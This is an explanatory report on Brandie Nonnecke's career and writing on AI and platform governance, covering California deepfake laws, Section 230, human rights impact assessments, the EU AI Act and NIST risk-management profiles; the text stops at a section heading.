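# Brandie Nonnecke's writing and stated positions on AI governance

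## Who Brandie Nonnecke is and what the debate is about

Brandie Nonnecke is a technology policy researcher and advocate who writes about the rules for online platforms and artificial intelligence (AI). Nonnecke founded the CITRIS Policy Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, directed it from late 2018 until 2025, and then became senior policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy nonprofit in Washington. The writing dates from 2019 to 2026 and covers social media, standards for AI developers, rules for AI buyers and bills in Congress. Much of it concerns who has to look for the harm a technology might do, how early they have to look, and what happens if nobody does.

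### From Berkeley to Washington

Nonnecke earned a doctorate in mass communications at Pennsylvania State University in 2013, with an emphasis on telecommunications policy, then took a postdoctoral position at Berkeley. In a career profile from February 2024, Karen Vo describes an early project there, the California Report Card. Residents used the site to grade the state government on issues such as health care policy and the cost of education. It also showed users each other's contributions to see whether they agreed. Nonnecke told Vo that the team had built a recommender system without realizing it, and that the work led to an interest in how platforms are run.

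CITRIS, short for the Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society, spans four University of California campuses. In late 2018 it made Nonnecke the first director of its new Policy Lab, now called CITRIS Tech Policy. The lab does research and recruits academics to help draft bills and brief legislators. In November 2023, for instance, Nonnecke and other University of California researchers briefed the Senate Commerce Committee, and Nonnecke gave feedback directly to the drafters of the White House's executive order on AI.

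Nonnecke held three other Berkeley posts alongside that one, all of them by February 2024:

- **Goldman School of Public Policy.** Nonnecke was an associate research professor at the school, which teaches and studies public policy, and directed its Tech Policy Initiative.
- **Berkeley Center for Law and Technology.** This is a teaching and research center at the law school; BCLT counted 18 full-time faculty in its 2022–2023 bulletin. Nonnecke was a faculty co-director and led a project on AI and platforms with the law professor Tejas Narechania. CITRIS described the project at its launch as a forum for students, academics, practicing lawyers and technology companies.
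- **AI Policy Hub.** Nonnecke co-directed this fellowship program, which the Policy Lab ran with Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. Its fellows are graduate students who do research meant for policymakers; CITRIS announced a class of six in September 2024.

In early 2025, Robert Rivas, the speaker of the California State Assembly, appointed Nonnecke to the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency, according to CITRIS's February 4 notice, *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*. California voters created the agency, now called CalPrivacy for short, in 2020. According to its website, it writes regulations under the state's privacy laws, investigates and audits businesses, and fines those that break the rules. The five board members set enforcement priorities and adopt the regulations, so each has one of five votes on what companies may do with Californians'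 data.

The move to ARI followed within months. An episode description from April 17, 2025, in Podimo's *TecHype* listing, still lists Nonnecke's Berkeley posts as current. By June 20 ARI had published an analysis under her name, and ALA's *Brandie Nonnecke, PhD* (2025), a speaker biography for a June 28 event, lists the Berkeley posts as former positions.

ARI is an advocacy group that Brad Carson, a former congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, founded in late 2023. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without a fixed limit under US tax law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* names Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving among the donors and rules out money from for-profit corporations and non-US entities. That policy removes one obvious conflict of interest, but ARI isn't neutral, since it exists to get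 particular safeguards into law. Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026) reported that ARI also opened a branch in September 2026 to advise state lawmakers on AI bills. That work gives ARI a stake in how much power the states keep.

For part of 2025, Nonnecke held the regulatory and advocacy posts at the same time. The transcript of a September 26 board meeting, published by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), lists Nonnecke among the members. Nicole Ozer, a civil liberties lawyer, has since taken the board seat. According to UC Law SF (2026), Rivas appointed Ozer in December 2025 and the agency announced the appointment on January 12, 2026. Smalley confirms in *California privacy agency appoints surveillance expert to board* that Ozer replaced Nonnecke, but gives no reason for the change. Some biographies, including Tech Policy Press'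 *Brandie Nonnecke*, mention Nonnecke's appointment but not its end.

Nonnecke still appears to be senior policy director at Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). NISO (2026), a standards organization for libraries and publishers, reported that Nonnecke gave a conference keynote under that title in February 2026, and ARI's *Team* page still listed Nonnecke in the role in October.

### The terms of the argument

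Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could cause more harm. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. It bans a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Chatbots mostly have to disclose that they are machines, and spam filters face almost no new duties. This approach lets regulators focus on the uses that could hurt people, but someone has to sort those uses in advance. That is hard for general-purpose AI, such as large language models, because people can use the same model for many purposes, from writing birthday poems to ranking job applicants.

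Impact assessments are one way to gauge risk. An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured review of the harms an AI system may cause and how to reduce them. Canada's federal government, for example, requires departments to complete a scored questionnaire before they automate decisions about people, and higher scores bring stricter safeguards. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) reviews how a product, practice or strategy affects people's internationally recognized rights, such as privacy or freedom of expression. Betsy Popken, who directs the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school, was overseeing an HRIA of large language models, according to speaker biographies from the CITRIS Policy Lab (2024). How well either kind of review works depends heavily on who conducts it and whether anyone must act on the findings. Many proposals would allow a company to comply by assessing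 itself, even if it did nothing with the results.

A conformity assessment is a narrower check, by the provider or an outside body, that a product meets legal or technical requirements. Under the AI Act, a company that sells applicant-screening software generally does this check itself. It documents how the product meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight, and declares that the product complies. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body. A product can pass and still cause harm that the requirements don't cover, so many proposals pair conformity assessment with an impact assessment.

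These tools all apply before or during a product's use, while liability applies afterward, through the courts. For online platforms in the United States, the central law is Section 230, which protects them from most liability for what their users post. Kenneth Zeran sued AOL for being slow to remove anonymous messages that falsely linked him to tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claim. Defenders of the law argue that without it, platforms would delete anything that might draw a lawsuit. Critics answer that it also protects companies whose own design choices spread the harm. Courts have not settled how far it protects a platform's recommendations, as opposed to the posts themselves. The Supreme Court declined to decide the question in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), and in 2024 the Third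 Circuit, a federal appeals court, let a suit over TikTok's recommendations go forward.

One alternative to immunity is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The idea has moved from platforms to AI. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to place this duty on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws.

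That last provision is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 shows the usual bargain. Large developers would have had to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and in return states could not have made or enforced laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July, the sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing substantive obligations on model developers in certain areas, including catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting.

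A federal law can set either a floor or a ceiling for state laws. A floor is a minimum that states may exceed. The federal medical privacy rules under HIPAA are a floor, so a state can protect patient records more strongly. A ceiling is a standard that states may not exceed. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 set national rules for commercial email and overrode most stricter state rules, leaving room mainly for state laws against deception. If Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents within 30 days, a state could require reports within three days only if the federal rule were a floor.

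In a letter to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged Congress to set strong federal rules while preserving the states' right to add to them. They warned against trading strong state laws for weaker federal ones. By contrast, Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry only if it unifies the rules and preempts state laws, because he considers a patchwork of rules costly and confusing.

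The cost of differing state laws depends on how companies respond. If they must build separate versions of a product for different states, they face the costs Londono describes. If they follow the strictest law everywhere, they spend much less, but the strictest state then sets the rules for the whole country, including people who never voted for its legislators. Advocates of a floor tend to accept this because they doubt that Congress will pass a strong law or update it quickly.

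### Which texts show Nonnecke's own view

ARI's letter is good evidence of what ARI wants but much weaker evidence of what Nonnecke thinks. The same caution applies to much of the material from 2019 to 2026, because Nonnecke has often written with others or on behalf of an institution.

Signed op-eds and interviews are the best guide to Nonnecke's positions. The author of an op-ed chooses its claim and takes responsibility for it, alone or with a co-author or two. An early example is an article on California's AI bills, on the World Economic Forum's *Brandie Nonnecke* page. Editors cut op-eds and often write the headlines, so the body of the text counts for more than the title. Interviews preserve a speaker's own words, though usually only a sentence or two, chosen by the reporter. Paraphrases are less direct. In July 2024, the CITRIS news page summarized a Nonnecke interview as encouraging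 federal enforcement of the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. That summary is probably accurate, but an employer's publicity staff are not the best source for how firmly Nonnecke put it or with what conditions.

Co-authored papers, such as the human rights paper and the Berkeley standards for developers of general-purpose AI, are weaker evidence of Nonnecke's view on any single point. A reader can't tell which author wrote a given recommendation, or who gave way on it. These papers still count, because putting one's name to a paper means being willing to defend it. Committee reports are weaker evidence still. Nonnecke co-chaired the University of California working group that issued recommendations on AI in October 2021, and a chair may well sign a compromise that falls short of the chair's own preference. A decision by the privacy agency's board is evidence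 of a member's view only if that member's vote or remarks are on record.

Nonnecke hosted TecHype, a video and podcast series that the Policy Lab launched in 2023 to cut through "myths and misinformation" about new technology, in the words of CITRIS's *TecHype video series debunks emerging tech*. Most of the full episodes are conversations with a guest. Hany Farid, a Berkeley specialist in digital forensics, discussed deepfakes in the first one, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed the risks and benefits of AI in UCSD-TV's *Debunking AI* (2023). Russell's warnings can't be taken as Nonnecke's own position, because inviting a guest shows little more than that the host thought the guest's view worth hearing.

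The series also includes short explainers on laws and policies, which CITRIS Policy Lab's *TecHype* page groups under the label "TLDR". These reflect the host's own judgment more closely. The description of the episode on SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, presents the case for regulation and the case for waiting as two open questions. The promotional text for the episode on AB 2602, a bill requiring performers' consent to digital replicas, leans in favor of the bill. The title refers to how the bill "will protect you", though the description also reports the film studios' objections. Promotional text is weak evidence of Nonnecke's views, however, and she may not have written it.

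The ARI analyses are the hardest to judge as evidence of Nonnecke's own views. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Brandie Nonnecke* page lists pieces on state AI laws, the Trump administration's AI plan and court cases over harm to children. Each has Nonnecke's name on it, so it is fair to attribute the arguments to Nonnecke. But an advocacy group is unlikely to publish a staff analysis that undercuts its own campaign, and what an author leaves out may reflect the employer's priorities. ARI's publications on a subject can also come from different people. Its *Research* page credits a June 2025 report on federal preemption to a colleague, Iskandar Haykel. Nonnecke's paper on state laws came out eight days later, but readers can't assume that it shares Haykel's case against preemption.

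The most convincing evidence that Nonnecke personally holds a view is that she stated it at Berkeley, when she had no obligation to ARI, and repeated it in Washington. A view that appears only after the move may reflect a sincere change of mind, a response to new events, or ARI's official position, and readers can seldom tell which from the text alone.

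## 2019 to 2022: platform responsibility and human rights assessments

In October 2019 California enacted AB 730, a law against deceptive videos and recordings of election candidates. In a WIRED op-ed that year, Nonnecke argued that the law was too weak, citing timing, misplaced responsibility, the burden of proof and inadequate remedies. Nonnecke made the same argument on a podcast. According to CITRIS's *California’s Anti-Deepfake Law*, Nonnecke believed the law had too many loopholes for malicious actors and put too little responsibility on platforms.

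### A video posted 61 days before an election

Halm, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn*, described the law soon after it passed. It applied only in the 60 days before an election and banned distributing materially deceptive audio or video of a candidate if the distributor intended to hurt the candidate's reputation or mislead voters and acted with "actual malice", meaning they knew the material was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A label disclosing the manipulation made distribution lawful. The candidate could sue for damages or a court order, but had to prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual civil test of more likely than not. Platforms kept their immunity under Section 230.

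Suppose someone posts a fake video on September 3, 2020, in which a candidate seems to promise to close the local hospital. The election is on November 3, 61 days later, so the upload falls one day outside AB 730's 60-day window. The law covers people who repost the video inside the window only if they act with malice, and most of them will believe it is real. The candidate could argue that leaving the video online counts as distributing it, but a court would have to agree.

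Moving the upload to September 4 solves the timing problem, but the candidate still has to find out who posted the video and prove what that person knew and intended. The platform could limit the spread within minutes, but AB 730 does not require it to. Winning damages the following spring would not change the election result.

Media groups opposed even this limited law. According to Courthouse News (2019), the California News Publishers Association said that education and better technology would help people recognize fakes without burdening free speech. The association also noted that candidates could already sue for defamation. Erwin Chemerinsky, the dean of Berkeley's law school, thought AB 730 was likely constitutional. The short window, malice requirement and heavy burden of proof that Nonnecke criticized probably helped the law's chances in court, because they limit how much legitimate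 speech it can punish and US courts are especially wary of limits on political speech.

### Whether a state can give platforms the job

In 2024 California tried to close some of these gaps. One law, AB 2839, extended the window from 60 days to 120, long enough to cover the September 3 video (Fortune, 2024). Berman (2024), the Assembly member who co-authored a second law, AB 2655, wrote that it would require the largest platforms to block election deepfakes they knew to be materially deceptive when an election was near, and to label them at other times. The advocacy group Common Cause stressed that bill's limits, which included a malice requirement and an exemption for parody and satire.

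X, the video platform Rumble and several content creators sued. In August 2025 Judge John Mendez of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for them on AB 2655. His *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) declares that the law conflicts with Section 230 and permanently bars California from enforcing any of it against X and Rumble. Section 230 forbids treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. Deciding whether to take down a user's video is a publisher's decision, so a state that penalizes a platform for deciding wrongly is treating it as a publisher.

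That ruling rests on Section 230 and leaves the plaintiffs' other claims undecided, including the First Amendment arguments noted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). CalMatters' *Deepfakes pose an obvious peril in politics* (2025), a column by Dan Walters, treats it instead as a finding that the law violated free speech. Mendez's free-speech ruling came on August 29 and concerned AB 2839, the law for people who distribute deepfakes. Lyons (2025) discusses that decision in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*. A satirical news site helped bring the case.

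The rulings leave Nonnecke's criticism of AB 730 intact, since a candidate facing the hospital video still needs help that only a platform can give quickly. But they suggest that a state has little power to require that help, at least by ordering platforms to remove posts. California has appealed, and the platforms have asked the appeals court to keep the block in place, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Even if the state wins on Section 230, or Congress amends it, the free-speech question remains. A platform that can be sued for leaving a video up, and risks nothing by taking it down, has a reason to remove satire as well. The exemption for satire helps only if the platform recognizes the video as satire. One of the videos behind the dispute showed Kamala Harris apparently admitting to being a "diversity hire". Its maker called it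 parody, and Governor Newsom vowed to outlaw such material.

### From single posts to whole systems

Nonnecke's longest text of this period, *Human rights impact assessments for AI* (Nonnecke and Dawson, 2022), deals with the systems behind such decisions and with finding harm before it happens. It examined how governments and companies were assessing AI and proposed ways to build human rights into the process. Co-author Philip Dawson was a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy, which published a first version in October 2021. Access Now, a digital rights organization, commissioned the research and published an expanded version a year later.

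The paper's discussion of the EU's Digital Services Act, then still a proposal, comes closest to the argument about AB 730. The act would have required platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year how their services, including content moderation and recommendations, affected fundamental rights. Independent auditors would check their compliance, and the platforms would have to report publicly. Under this approach, a regulator can ask whether a platform looked for ways its recommendations spread election fakes, and what it did about them, without having to rule on any individual video.

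Nonnecke and Dawson called the public reporting a promising step, but they also wanted platforms to consult independent human rights experts and affected groups, and auditors to have human rights expertise. The EU adopted the law in October 2022 and kept the yearly assessments and outside audits. The law makes platforms responsible in a way that AB 730 did not, but an annual report does little to help a candidate who needs a video removed within days.

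### Why human rights law, and not AI ethics

By 2021, public and private bodies had issued at least 170 sets of AI principles or guidelines. Nonnecke and Dawson saw growing agreement on the main principles, such as fairness, accountability and transparency, but little agreement on what these require in practice. The institutions that wrote the guidelines had different priorities and started from different ethical theories. Nonnecke and Dawson argued that the terms of human rights law are more stable after decades of interpretation in treaties, legislation and court decisions.

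Non-discrimination is their main example. An ethics code may require a bank to use AI fairly without defining what counts as unfair. Discrimination law has cases on lending, hiring and housing, including cases about neutral-looking rules that mostly exclude one group. A developer can use these cases to decide what to test for. The law also makes some ethical ideals binding. Public bodies must generally give people reasons for a decision against them and a chance to contest it, and an agency that relies on a system nobody can explain may be unable to do either.

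The argument is stronger for governments than for companies because human rights treaties mainly bind states. For businesses, Nonnecke and Dawson rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011 but which companies have no direct legal duty to follow. Human rights law also doesn't settle which right should take priority when two conflict, as voters' interest in an honest election and freedom of expression did in the deepfake cases.

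Nonnecke and Dawson distinguish AIAs from HRIAs mainly by scope. An AIA usually starts with the system and its training data, and looks for measurable problems such as bias. For a face recognition system, it might compare error rates across groups. An HRIA starts with the people affected, and would also examine whether some of them stay away from protests because the cameras might misidentify them. It may cover the country where the system will run, its legal protections, and the record of the company's business partners. Nonnecke and Dawson wanted to connect the two so that the technical findings inform the human rights questions. They warned that a narrow AIA can give the false impression that a company has examined the risks properly.

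They draw on three cases, which differ in how much they prove:

- **Canada's directive.** Nonnecke and Dawson found that federal departments had published few of the required assessments since the rule took effect in 2020, and critics blamed weak enforcement. This is fairly good evidence that a legal duty to assess isn't enough by itself.
- **Facebook in Myanmar.** Facebook commissioned an HRIA of its role in the genocide of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Two researchers, Mark Latonero and Aaina Agarwal, later criticized the review for missing the most important harms from Facebook's AI-enabled tools. They warned that a one-time review after the fact can become "ethics washing", and recommended starting at the design stage and repeating the work.
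- **Sidewalk Labs in Toronto.** This affiliate of Google's parent company planned a "smart city" district, and an HRIA examined more than 50 proposed digital products before the project had final approval. Nonnecke and Dawson present it as a possible example of early assessment and say that it strengthened the project's governance. But the final report never became public, and when the company abandoned the project in 2020 it blamed economic uncertainty. The case shows that an early HRIA is feasible, but not that it changed the outcome.

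The Toronto review also took a lot of work, including consultations with experts and residents. Nonnecke and Dawson accepted that this would be too expensive for most products and suggested "light touch" HRIAs for smaller ones. That is sensible, but it brings back an earlier problem, because someone must decide which products should get only a light review.

### A hiring tool under the draft AI Act

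The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 addressed that question by sorting AI systems into risk tiers, which the final law kept. Its bans included systems that manipulate people through subliminal techniques, and its high-risk list included hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The draft generally required people who made deepfakes to disclose them, much as AB 730's labeling option encouraged.

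Consider a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. Under the draft, it would go through these steps:

1. It checks the Act's list of high-risk uses and finds recruitment software there.
2. It sets up a risk management process, checks its training data, writes technical documentation and provides for human oversight.
3. It carries out the conformity assessment itself before sale. If the company follows an official European technical standard, known as a harmonized standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers.
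4. It sells the software, monitors how it performs and reports serious incidents to the authorities.

Suppose the software marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, and so rejects many women returning from maternity leave. If the company tested it only against employers' past choices, the rankings could look accurate. The company might honestly declare that its product complies, and an applicant might never learn why she was rejected. Nonnecke and Dawson objected that self-assessment carries a conflict of interest. They also worried that standards bodies, where human rights groups have little presence, would write standards that missed human rights issues.

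They wanted self-assessment backed by monitoring, with an independent review when something went wrong. They didn't ask for outside assessment of every high-risk product because such assessments can be extremely expensive and qualified assessors are hard to find. They wanted affected people, or groups acting for them, to be able to report harm and trigger an investigation. They also wanted governments to help human rights experts take part in writing standards, for instance by paying for travel.

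Some regulators and advocates had suggested using the data protection impact assessments that EU privacy law already required. Nonnecke and Dawson saw three problems with this. The assessments focus on personal data, so they could miss an AI system that controls a power grid. They deal mainly with individuals and may overlook harm to groups. Practice also varies between countries, and there is no general duty to publish the results.

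More basically, a developer might avoid the high-risk rules by labeling its own system low-risk. Nonnecke and Dawson warned that developers who set their own risk level have a reason to understate it. The draft gave some protection because it classed recruitment software as high-risk whatever its seller thought. But Article 6 of the Act as adopted in 2024 lets a provider decide that a product on the list isn't high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasoning, and authorities can fine it for misclassifying a product to avoid the rules. Software that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so the ranking tool couldn't use this exception, though a tool that only converts résumés to a common format might.

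### What became of the proposed changes

Nonnecke and Dawson's clearest request was for Article 9 to make human rights an explicit part of risk management. The adopted Article 9 does this by requiring providers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 27 also requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its effect on fundamental rights before they deploy it. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. It generally doesn't cover a private employer that buys the ranking software, so in the hiring case the seller still does the main review of rights.

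The proposal for outside assessment after serious incidents succeeded only in part. Under the proposal, a provider would submit to an independent assessment after a serious incident or a failure to monitor its product, perhaps with the product off the market in the meantime. The adopted Act requires the provider to report and investigate serious incidents. Authorities can examine the product and order its withdrawal, but an incident doesn't automatically lead to an independent conformity assessment. The Act also lets anyone complain to the authorities about a suspected violation and gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. Both would help the rejected applicant, provided she knows that the employer used AI.

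They also asked for a clear, published method for assigning risk levels to new systems and revising old ones. Article 7 of the adopted Act lists factors for the Commission to weigh when it changes the high-risk list, such as how much people depend on the result and whether they can reverse the harm. Article 6 calls for guidelines with practical examples. The factors and guidelines make decisions easier to predict, but the Commission must still judge how to weigh the factors.

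The Act requires regular reviews of its list of banned practices, but the Commission can't add a ban by itself. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine prohibited practices. Lawmakers had to pass a new law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, to add the ninth. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, and it took effect this month.

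The same law postponed the rules that matter most for the hiring tool, which the AI Act had set for August 2026. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment will apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2, 2028. One reason for the delay is that the standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonized standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. So the ranking software can still be sold without the self-assessment that Nonnecke and Dawson considered too weak.

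The Omnibus may help with one part of the problem. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Without data on ethnicity, a company can't easily check whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group.

Other critics, including Raposo (2026), think the Act overregulates high-risk AI. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo also argues that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes while gaining time. Each added review costs money, and the expense is hardest on small companies. Nonnecke and Dawson's idea of an outside review only after trouble appears is a reasonable way to limit that cost, but some people must suffer harm, and someone must notice it, before the review begins.

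### Rights or risks

Access Now had earlier argued for a different starting point in a February 2021 post by three of its staff, "The EU Should Regulate AI on the Basis of Rights, Not Risks", which Nonnecke and Dawson cite. The case for a rights-based law is that people hold their rights whatever risk category a product falls into. For example, a chatbot's low-risk classification doesn't excuse discrimination against a disabled user. Ranking products by risk can also obscure serious harm to a few people when the average risk is low, and it encourages companies to argue about categories instead of showing that they respect people's rights.

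Defenders of risk tiers answer that regulators have limited staff and can't demand the same proof for every product. Applying a rights-based law also involves weighing interests. Most rights, including privacy and free expression, allow necessary and proportionate limits, and judging proportionality involves assessing how much harm a measure does.

Nonnecke and Dawson accept much of Access Now's criticism but not its conclusion. They warn that impact assessments could become "smokescreens" for human rights abuses and that products placed in the wrong category could escape oversight. They also say assessments should be able to stop a project when no safeguard is good enough. But they keep the risk tiers and propose to improve them by making human rights part of the test for assigning products to tiers. Even their light-touch HRIAs would vary with a project's risk. Access Now was also working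 within the EU's framework by then, and in September 2021 it published proposals for fixing the draft Act.

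## 2022 to 2025: standards for AI developers and rules for AI buyers

Nonnecke and Dawson had worried that standards bodies would write AI standards without much thought for human rights. From 2022, Nonnecke helped write AI standards guidance, mainly with Anthony Barrett, a researcher on AI risk, and Jessica Newman, who directed the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity. They built on the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, released in January 2023.

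### Guidance for the worst cases

NIST's draft framework acknowledged catastrophic risks but gave developers little detailed guidance on them. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) sought to provide it. Nonnecke was one of its four authors, along with Dan Hendrycks, founder of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The paper recommended that developers consider misuses as well as intended uses, include catastrophic harm in their risk assessments, identify harms to human rights, and report risks and incidents. It also addressed failures that could affect several critical fields at once. If hospitals, banks and power companies all relied on the same model, for example, a single flaw could disrupt all three.

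The paper called NIST's framework "soft law", meaning voluntary norms that can still have legal effects. A court or an insurer might expect an AI company to show that it made reasonable use of the framework, as evidence of due care. Legislators can also turn voluntary guidance into binding rules.

The paper also proposed a general-purpose AI supplement to the framework. Barrett, Newman, Nonnecke and others then wrote one themselves and published it in 2023. The latest version, 1.1, is *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). NIST uses "profile" to mean an adaptation of the general framework to a particular technology or industry. This one is mainly for developers of the largest models and treats nine steps as the minimum.

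### Following one risk to a release decision

NIST's framework has four parts. "Govern" covers who is responsible for what, "Map" covers finding risks, "Measure" covers testing for them, and "Manage" covers what to do about them. A company could use the framework, for example, when it wants to release a model it has trained to write text and make images.

Under Map, the company lists the misuses it can reasonably foresee, whatever it built the model for. Disinformation is one of the profile's examples. Someone could use the model to make a version of the fake hospital video for each of 500 towns, with the local candidate and hospital. The company then considers whose rights this would affect, using questions that Barrett and colleagues drew from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including one about participation in government.

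Barrett and colleagues want developers to weigh how bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is. They list damage to public trust or democratic processes among the factors that can make an impact severe or even catastrophic. The company also sets a threshold for unacceptable risk. For example, it might decide not to release any model that lets one person with no technical skill run a convincing campaign across many towns. The threshold is supposed to reflect what society considers unacceptable, not only how much risk the company is willing to take. For the most advanced models, Barrett and colleagues suggest a safety margin because testers may have missed some abilities.

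Under Measure, a red team (a group that tries to make the system misbehave) attempts to run such a campaign. It tests an early version of the model and then the final one, because later training can introduce new weaknesses. The paper recommends bringing in independent testers and cites Anthropic's advice that experts spend more than 100 hours in total probing a model. The company should keep tracking the risk even if nobody can measure how many voters the fakes would persuade.

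Suppose the red team produces all 500 fakes in an afternoon. Under Manage, the company could ban political impersonation, label the model's output as AI-generated, and at first offer access only through its own servers, where it can detect abuse and cut people off. It then tests again. If the risk is still above its threshold, it should not release the model. Otherwise, it releases the model in stages, watches for misuse and publishes what it found.

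The company needs to decide separately whether to publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once the weights are published, the company can't recall them, and anyone can copy them and train the safeguards away. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend first releasing the model without its weights, then publishing them only if no substantial harm emerges over a long enough period.

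The procedure requires a company to consider disinformation before release, but the company still chooses the threshold and judges whether the model meets it. Nonnecke and Dawson saw this same conflict of interest in self-assessment. Publishing the reasoning would help outsiders challenge a lenient judgment, but they could not overrule it.

### Three recommendations to lawmakers

In November 2023 Nonnecke, Barrett and Newman published a policy brief for lawmakers in the United States and the EU. CITRIS's *Nonnecke co-authors policy brief on AI risk management standards* summarizes its three recommendations:

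1. Require developers of advanced AI systems to follow appropriate risk management standards and guidance.
2. Make sure that general-purpose AI, foundation models and generative AI go through enough testing before release to reveal and reduce any severe risks.
3. Back AI rules with adequate oversight by enforcement agencies and with penalties for those who break them.

The first is the clearest call for a binding duty, since it would require developers to do what NIST only suggests. The second would probably need a law too, because NIST can't make a company test its model or delay a release. The third is a demand on governments, but penalties make sense only if developers have a duty they can violate.

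The next month, the op-ed *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems?* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2023) argued that voluntary measures weren't enough. It noted that the top AI companies had made commitments and taken some early steps. But OpenAI's board had just dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. Nonnecke and her five co-authors took this as a sign that commitments are fragile when they depend on a company's executives. They wanted Congress to make standards binding on developers of the most advanced models, and they criticized EU governments that were trying to weaken the AI Act's rules for such models.

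### Can a company comply on paper?

A company could document all nine steps and still release the same model it would have released without them. The 2022 paper's guidance was meant to be measurable "or at least documentable". That was reasonable, since nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe with any confidence, but a document may show only that a meeting took place. In an example from the profile, xAI released Grok-1 in stages before publishing the weights, much as the profile recommends, but Nonnecke and her co-authors didn't know what safety testing the company had done.

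The team's own trial of the guidance ran into the same problem. Barrett and colleagues rated GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 high, medium or low on how far their developers had followed each step, or "unclear" where they found too little information. They used only public information and acknowledged that this limited the test. A careful company that published little could score worse than a careless one with a good report. Soft law may give companies another reason to produce paperwork for their lawyers, if courts will accept it as evidence of due care. The brief's call for enforcement is a good answer to this, provided that regulators can see the tests as well as the paperwork.

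Enforcement is a weaker answer to the objection that companies shape the standards that bind them. Barrett and colleagues based the profile partly on what DeepMind, OpenAI and Hugging Face were already doing, and AI developers were among those who commented on drafts. A step that some company has already taken is clearly feasible, but this approach risks making whatever the leading companies find convenient the most that anyone asks of them. Some of the profile's recommendations go further, such as redress for people an AI system harms and a suggestion that developers of frontier models no more than triple the computing power used for training before they stop and test again.

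Making a standard binding also gives companies more reason to lobby over its wording, and none of the brief's three recommendations deals with who writes it. In their earlier paper, Nonnecke and Dawson proposed helping human rights experts take part in standards bodies, which would be a partial remedy.

According to CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, Google paid for a separate guide to generative AI that Nonnecke co-authored. The team interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 300 people in similar jobs. The funding is relevant because Google also developed one of the four models that Nonnecke and colleagues had rated, though it doesn't show that Google influenced the findings.

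Later evidence supports the case for binding rules. In February 2026 the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published a profile for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Nonnecke was not an author. The profile acknowledges that competition and the pursuit of profit may lead some companies to neglect risk management, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, recommends steps close to the profile's, including threat modeling, tests for dangerous capabilities and incident reporting, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. But CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes risk management as still uneven, so experts seem to agree on these steps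 more than developers are willing to take them.

### The University of California as a buyer

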